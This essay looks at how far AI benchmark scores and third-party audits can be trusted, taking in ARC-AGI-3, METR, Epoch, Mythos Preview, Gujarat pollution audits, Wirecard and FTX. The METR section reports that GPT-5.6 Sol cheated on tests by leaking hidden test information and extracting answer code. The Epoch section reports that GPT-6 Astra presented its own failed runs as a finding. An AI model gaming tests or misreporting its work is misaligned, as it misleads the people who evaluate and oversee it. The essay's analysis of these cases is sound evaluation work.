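A model runs inside other software, often called a harness, which determines what tools it can use and how much it can remember of its earlier work. The effect of the harness is easiest to see in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. People had solved all 135 games with no preparation, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring penalises trial and error heavily. On each level the score is

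(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

so a model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 gets 1%.

The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in this setup. OpenAI objected that the harness threw away the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the harness also discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The foundation now also publishes scores from an adapted setup that preserves the reasoning and condenses old material.

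| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the rest from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November, was the first model to reach 100%.

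Memory seems to explain most of the gap. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are correct, but they support different claims. The 100% shows that the model can master these games with memory features that OpenAI's customers can also use, but not that it is better at them than Fable 5.2, which leads on the only setup where both have a score. Similar reversals have occurred on other tests. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that on ShellBench, a test of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi and lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code.

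The adapted setup is at least general-purpose, whereas a harness designed for a particular game can contain much of the solution. Before the launch, the older model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the builders of its harness knew and 0% on one they didn't.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated this when it published Astra's results. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people do has neither.

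### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers also have to decide what counts as solving a task. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

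METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the test, and the estimate becomes very sensitive to the results on those tasks. Suppose β is 0.6 and the longest tasks take 16 hours. A model that completes 45% of those has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that completes 85% has a horizon of about 290 hours. Results on a handful of long tasks can account for most of that difference.

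METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. For example, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to mark it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

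| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for a customer, who doesn't get working software when a model cheats. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the job honestly, so the rule can understate its ability. Scores can also overstate ability, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success.

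If cheating counts as success, a model that steals the answer gets the same credit as one that does the work. Breaking into a test takes some skill and is relevant to anyone worried about hacking, but it's poor evidence that the model can write the software. Counting cheating as success also produced a figure far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. It may also bias the estimate upwards. If the model cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, discarding those attempts removes tasks it would otherwise have failed.

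METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the company, and a trend is little help in spotting a model that departs from it. METR's report, which OpenAI reviewed before publication, gives all three figures. A reader who saw only one would have thought the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 if it was the first figure, or far ahead of every other model if it was the last.

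### High scores and unfinished work

A model can score well on a benchmark without cheating and still be of little use at work, because benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that time-horizon charts greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can handle inside those companies.

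Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, including designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. The leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

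*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top Epoch's index of benchmark scores. An employer who picked either of them for its index ranking would still have needed someone to correct its work.

Epoch's test is small, and the markers were judging attempts to do their own jobs. The test's results also go out of date quickly. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

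The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best model met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The record rose to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and to 41.3% by November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Someone who still quoted the 2.5% to play down AI would also be misleading people with a true result.

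### Mythos Preview and the mistake of disbelief

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for a public release. It gave a group of organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the first members included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase.

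Anthropic's Mythos announcement was good publicity, and most outsiders couldn't test its claims. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who said the announcement smelled overhyped and complained that people couldn't evaluate the model themselves. Others noted that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released without any catastrophe, did about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responds to critics who thought he had been too alarmist, and puts the chance that they were right at "50/50".

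In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that the debate had tended to mix up, finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in). Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

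The doubters had relied on genuine scores, but some came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had given its partners a much stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, with the best models already scoring close to the maximum. If two models both get 95% on a test where about 5% of the questions are faulty, the test can't show which is better. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became clear on newer, harder tests.

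Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the world's most thoroughly checked pieces of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several other AI tools, so there may have been little left to find.

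Some of the scores in Epoch's index came from Anthropic's own tests, so the review was not wholly independent of the company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run its own tests of the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier ones. But the technology journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

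Anthropic's decision not to release the model was weak evidence either way. A company would hold back a dangerous model, but it might also hold back a disappointing one to hide that it fell short of the company's claims. Anthropic's willingness to let AISI test the model was better evidence, because a company making a false claim would have had good reason to refuse. Theranos refused when Hunter asked for a comparison with Stanford's laboratory.

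## Why do paid auditors pass companies that should fail?

Companies often choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. It is the norm for audits of company accounts, food safety and factory emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market that worked differently.

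A company can influence the result of its audit at several stages. Before it signs a contract, it can ask a few auditors how they would treat a doubtful item and hire the one whose answer it likes. It then agrees with the auditor on what she will examine. Accounting standards fix much of the scope of a financial audit, but in a voluntary audit the company can leave out a product or factory that worries it. During the audit, the company's staff supply most of the documents and explanations. Afterward, the company decides whether to hire her again.

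Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from a client and expects to keep it for ten more years. Failing the client could cost her $2 million. If a false clean report has a 10% chance of coming to light, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make an honest report more profitable (0.1 × 20 = 2). Many audit firms would go bankrupt before paying that much.

Auditors can also favour a client without lying. Max Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An auditor has to make many judgements, such as whether one of the client's customers will pay a bill, and she can sincerely side with the client on each one.

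### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A 1996 court order requires highly polluting plants there to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator.

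The scheme required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

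The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly moved 233 to a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. Plants in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

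Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust). In the repeat readings, 59% were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that band. Ordinary variation between visits would scatter the readings, so it can't explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

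The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. The drop therefore can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

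The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the cleaning up was done by the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered its power cut off more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. More accurate audits would probably have achieved little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

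The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pollution reported under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The results also cover only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the people who repeated their readings. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

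India later adopted part of the reform nationally. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors but leave the amount and method of payment to guidelines. Under the rules, an auditor's duties also include audits that the project's owner assigns, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment.

### What a clean audit was worth

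The experiment makes it possible to estimate the likelihood ratio of a real audit. Here a clean report means that the auditor reported one pollutant as within its limit. Let c be the share of readings that are truly within the limit, according to the repeat measurements, and r the share that auditors report as within it. If auditors never fail a compliant reading, the false passes make up r − c of all readings, so

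P(clean report | over the limit) = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Under the old system, this was (0.845 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557), or 65%. The likelihood ratio was 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Truly within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Reported within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a violation passes | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean report | 1.5 | 7.1 |
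| Belief after a clean report, starting from 50% | 61% | 88% |

The likelihood ratios are upper limits because the calculation assumes auditors never wrongly failed a compliant reading. If auditors wrongly failed 5% of compliant readings, the ratios would be about 1.3 and 4.3, and the reform would still have made a clean report much more informative.

Particulate readings under the old system were even less informative. A clean reading had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.13, so it should have raised a reader's belief that a plant was compliant from 50% to no more than 53%. Gujarat's regulator had apparently noticed that the reports were of little use, since its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

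### Wirecard's missing cash

Gujarat's audit firms competed mainly on price and were probably little known outside the industry. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had a far more valuable reputation to protect, but it still approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade.

Wirecard handled payments between shops, banks and card companies. It joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018 and was worth €24 billion at its peak that year. It said partner companies did business for it in Asian countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held large sums from this business at OCBC, a bank in Singapore.

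In early 2016 EY wrote to the trustee's firm, Citadelle, to confirm the balances. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that the trustee's written reply had Wirecard's managers rushing to find an explanation. The trustee then told EY that he did hold the cash.

Auditors normally verify a bank balance by asking the bank. But between 2016 and 2018, EY did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have cash in an account, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to use the trustee's information. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account there, Fortune (2020) reported.

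The documents were weak evidence because Wirecard and its trustee could supply them whether or not the money existed. A reply from OCBC would have been much harder to fake. If secrecy law prevented the bank from replying, EY could have asked Wirecard to authorise it to answer, or to transfer some of the money to an account in Germany. If Wirecard refused, EY would have had a good reason not to sign the accounts.

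### How the regulator treated the reporters

In January and February 2019, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma of the Financial Times reported allegations that Wirecard had used forged and backdated contracts. Wirecard's shares plunged, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded by banning short sales of them for two months. In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint accusing the two reporters of market manipulation, according to PYMNTS. Wirecard also harassed the reporters, according to *Q&A*, an interview by the Committee to Protect Journalists.

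The ban stopped new bets by the investors with the strongest reason to look for fraud. It probably also reassured shareholders, who could reasonably think a regulator would not defend a company it suspected. Munich prosecutors eventually closed the case against the reporters. They found no evidence that the pair had leaked inside information and called the reporting "fundamentally accurate", according to the Daily Herald.

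EY seems to have had suspicions too. According to a Berliner Zeitung report, EY told APAS, the German body that oversees auditors, about possible irregularities on 13 February 2019. Members of parliament quoted the report in a question to the government (published with the answer in Bundesregierung's *Konzernabschlüsse der Wirecard AG*). The report appeared only in September 2020, after Wirecard collapsed. In the meantime, EY had approved Wirecard's 2018 accounts, so shareholders saw a clean opinion and not the warning.

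Wirecard said in 2019 that it had moved the money to the Philippines. It also hired KPMG, another Big Four firm, for a special investigation, but KPMG could not confirm that the money existed. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. The shares fell 60% that day, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

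Wirecard was also paying KPMG, so being paid by a company doesn't always stop an auditor from checking it properly. But KPMG had specific allegations to investigate and no earlier opinions on Wirecard to defend. If EY had admitted in 2019 that the cash might not exist, people would have asked why it had accepted the balances in previous years.

### The consequences for EY

APAS (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany for two years. Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. Seven others gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them.

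The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that APAS considered the audits at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, but did not establish criminal intent. German law caps EY's liability at €4 million unless it acted with intent, while Wirecard's administrator and former shareholders are claiming billions. Losing business may have hurt EY more than the fine did. Its German clients Commerzbank, DWS and KfW all left, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

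In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that shareholders could not pursue EY through the collective case over Wirecard's false accounts. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* explains that such a case covers only false information given to the market, and that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts. Investors can still sue EY individually. In Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), their lawyers acknowledged the court's view that EY is liable only for intentional harm that offends public policy, but they think their evidence meets that standard.

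The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, began in December 2022. Everyone in court accepts there was a huge fraud, but Braun denies taking part and says other managers deceived him. The court expects to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Boursorama's *Scandale Wirecard : jugement attendu le 14 janvier*. The presiding judge has said in court that EY could have exposed the problem more than a year earlier.

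Wirecard shows the danger of letting a client and its associates supply the evidence for an audit more clearly than it shows a conflict of interest, and it doesn't prove that EY approved the accounts to keep its fee. An auditor chosen and paid by a regulator could also have mistakenly trusted that evidence, but would have had less to lose by insisting on an answer from the bank.

### Shopping for a credit rating

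Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to judge how risky they were. Investors treated AAA, the highest rating, as a sign that a security was very safe. If an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency (Scholl, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*).

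A bank that shops around for ratings gets inflated ones even when every agency is honest, because it keeps only the most favourable opinion. Shopping around also gives agencies a reason to become less honest, since an agency that keeps refusing AAA ratings loses fees to its competitors.

Scholl argues that the agencies could expect penalties only about a decade later, and never large enough to threaten their survival. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $20 million penalty ten years away is equivalent to about $7.7 million today.

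Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support the idea that fees affected credit ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that a bank would pay even for a rating it disliked.

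Randomly assigning auditors would prevent companies from shopping for lenient ones, but Scholl objects that it would also remove auditors' incentive to compete by developing better methods. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat suggests a way to restore that incentive, but it requires a benchmark for accuracy. A college can measure a chimney's emissions within days, whereas a rating agency's mistake may not show until borrowers default years later.

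### What keeps auditors honest

Auditors have reasons to resist pressure from their clients. Those who give in can face lawsuits and fines and lose clients who need a credible auditor, as Arthur Andersen did after Enron's collapse. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

These pressures have limits. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. Damage to an auditor's reputation also comes late, since clients and investors usually learn that an audit was bad only after a company has failed.

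Famous failures also make auditing look worse than it is. If an auditor finds an invented sale before the company publishes its accounts, she can refuse to sign until the company removes it. Outsiders then see correct accounts and never hear about the problem. Other companies expect an auditor to check, so they don't invent sales. The small share of exposed frauds that Dyck and colleagues credited to auditors therefore understates how useful auditors are.

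Financial audits work best on claims that can be checked against records outside the company. For example, an auditor who asked Theranos's customers for confirmation would probably have exposed Holmes's false claims about revenue from the military and drug companies.

### What inspections of auditors measure

Regulators also inspect the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse, reviews a selection of each firm's audits. Part I.A of its inspection report contains the most serious findings, which concern audits where the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

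The Big Four's rate of such deficiencies fell from 26% of inspected audits in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. In 2025 the rate was 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The next two firms did much worse, with 33% at Grant Thornton and 34% at BDO. The board found problems in 39% of all the audits it inspected in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

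The PCAOB (2026) states in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor may skip an important test of a company whose figures happen to be correct, or do every test properly and still miss a clever fraud. So deficiency rates can't replace the missing figure in the likelihood ratio, the share of companies with false accounts that pass. In Gujarat, the colleges could estimate such a figure because they measured the pollution again, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors mainly check whether the auditor did her work properly. That can still be valuable. An inspector who read EY's Wirecard files could have seen that OCBC had never confirmed the cash.

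The rates also don't describe the average audit. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an audit industry body, says inspectors concentrate on particular audits and areas of risk, so the results may not be comparable between firms or years. The samples are also small. EY had three deficient audits out of 64 in 2025, and even if inspectors had picked the 64 at random, the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%.

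But chance can't explain the whole improvement. EY had 18 deficient audits out of 64 the year before, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that random variation produced the Big Four's combined improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. Either the firms' audits got better or the inspections changed.

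Some evidence supports the second explanation. Ellis (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, lost her job in July 2025 and that the board's budget has since been cut. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and that its financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. But the Big Four's results had already improved in 2024, before Williams left, so the firms probably deserve some of the credit. A second team could help settle the question by inspecting a sample of the same audits without knowing the first team's findings.

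Investors also see only part of what inspectors find. Under US law, the board can't publish its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control if the firm deals with them satisfactorily within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but it means investors may rely on an audit for a year without knowing that inspectors had doubts about the firm's quality control.

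## What does a compelling mission do to scrutiny?

Auditors sometimes go easy on a company because they want its fees, but other people do so because they admire its mission. Some of those who trusted Theranos, for example, probably admired its promise of cheap, nearly painless blood tests.

A mission could weaken scrutiny in four ways. Outsiders may take good aims as a sign of honesty or competence. People who share the aims are more likely to join the company, fund it or advise it, which leaves fewer sceptics in a position to notice problems. Someone who raises a doubt may seem to be obstructing a good cause. Managers may excuse small deceptions because they consider the goal so important. Economists have fairly good evidence that admired companies get lenient treatment. The evidence for the rest is mostly individual cases and experiments that other researchers couldn't replicate.

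### Lighter penalties for admired companies

The halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality influence how we judge unrelated ones. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview with a lecturer who acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version also liked his appearance and accent more, although he was the same man in both.

In *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong, Kubik and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar effect on prosecutors. They studied 131 US cases from 1989 to 2016 in which companies faced penalties for bribing foreign officials. A ratings firm had scored each company on about 60 indicators of social responsibility, such as charitable giving and pension funding. For the same revenue from bribes, companies that scored one point higher paid about 30% less in penalties, a difference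 of $6.6 million at the average penalty of $22 million. A company could earn a point by consistently giving more than 1.5% of its pre-tax earnings to charity.

Responsible companies might have paid less serious bribes. To account for this, the economists used the length of the legal code in each company's home state. Companies in states with longer codes tend to score higher, and there is no obvious reason why their foreign subsidiaries would pay less serious bribes. Using only the differences in scores predicted by code length, the economists estimated that one additional point cut penalties by 65%. The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size, because companies in those states could differ in other ways that matter to prosecutors, such as the lawyers they hire.

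Prosecutors may have been sympathetic to these companies, or they may have expected jurors to be. An earlier version of the research, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), found no link between a company's score and either the kind of bribes it paid or how much it cooperated. It attributed the lower fines to a halo effect.

Prosecutors already knew about the bribes in all these cases, so the research measures leniency after wrongdoing has come to light. It is harder to tell whether a good reputation also delays discovery. Companies in the sample had an average score of about −1, compared with 0.1 for rated companies in general. This could be because responsible companies bribe less often, in which case their reputation is real evidence, or because prosecutors are slower to pursue them.

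### Does doing good make people more willing to cheat?

According to the theory of moral licensing, people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. This could explain why managers of an admirable company cut corners, but the best-known experiments have replicated poorly.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported in 2001 that people who had just been given a chance to show they weren't prejudiced were more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited a man better. Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Licensing via Credentials* (2024), under a plan they had registered in advance. They found no consistent effect, according to FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, an entry in a database of replications.

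In 2009, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues found that people who wrote about positive traits then gave less to charity. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect* (2014) reports two repeats of the study, with 105 and 150 students, that didn't confirm this. If the effect were as large as in the original study, each repeat had a 95% chance of detecting it, and the chance that both would miss it was 1 in 400. A third attempt, with 940 people recruited online, also failed, according to FORRT's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*.

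Experiments give just as little support to the more hopeful idea that thinking about morality keeps people honest. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely gave people an incentive to overstate how many puzzles they had solved. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* reports that people who had first recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles than people who had recalled ten books. When 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 people, they couldn't reproduce the result, according to Medical Xpress's *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018).

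Moral licensing may still exist in some settings. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, suggests that it depends on whether other people are watching. The experiments are also poor models of an executive who spends years persuading herself that a false statement to investors will help save lives. Researchers have little direct evidence on whether moral licensing occurs in such cases.

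### The believers at Alameda

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had said he was making money to give it away, an idea he got from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Much of the evidence about how the movement treated him comes from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, which drew on documents and interviews with seven people.

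Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay launched his first company, the trading firm Alameda Research, in 2017, and planned to donate half its profits to effective altruist causes. A former engineer told TIME that almost all the early employees were effective altruists. The first backers were too. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million in cryptocurrency. TIME's sources said that without such backers, raising close to that much would have taken months and the terms would have been worse.

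But believers were also the first to object. In April 2018, Alameda's other four managers confronted Bankman-Fried. They had written a document accusing him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused to resign, so they left, along with about half of the 30 employees, and he rebuilt the firm with a few close allies. People who shared his aims had still noticed the problems, but those who stayed were mostly people who trusted him.

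Mac Aulay and others also warned leaders of the movement, including William MacAskill, the philosopher who had persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn money for charity. A senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". One early employee kept quiet because Bankman-Fried's influence could have hurt anyone who wanted to work in the movement.

Devotion to the cause may have made the doubts unwelcome, but TIME's account leaves room for other explanations, and a rich donor with no mission might have got the same benefit of the doubt. MacAskill and Bankman-Fried were old friends, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier internal politics. Her warnings were about dishonesty and bad management, and nobody had evidence of a specific crime. A lot of money was also at stake. In under nine months of 2022, FTX's charitable fund gave away more than $160 million,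 including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

A text exchange from 2022 shows the mission's influence more clearly. MacAskill had offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, and Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. Even if that was true, it didn't help anyone judge whether Bankman-Fried's accounts were honest.

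Bankman-Fried may also have used the goal to excuse dishonesty. Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda, testified in 2023 that he thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit his utilitarian ethics, in which only the overall consequences matter. She had pleaded guilty and had reason to shift blame to him. The managers who confronted him in 2018 described a simpler motive, writing that he would lie "for his own gain".

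### What FTX's backers and grantees had checked

FTX raised roughly $2 billion from investors such as Sequoia Capital, SoftBank and Tiger Global. Fortune (2022) reviewed two sets of spreadsheets that Bankman-Fried had sent to potential investors and found them disorganised, mislabelled in places and nothing like audited accounts.

According to The Edge Singapore, Sequoia told its investors that it had reviewed unaudited statements before it first backed FTX in July 2021, and that it had asked several times about FTX's relationship with Alameda. As late as May 2022, Sequoia received assurances that FTX's money wasn't financing Alameda. But anyone hiding such transfers would have given the same assurances, so Sequoia learned almost nothing by asking again. Independent records of what FTX owed its customers and what it held would have been much harder to fake.

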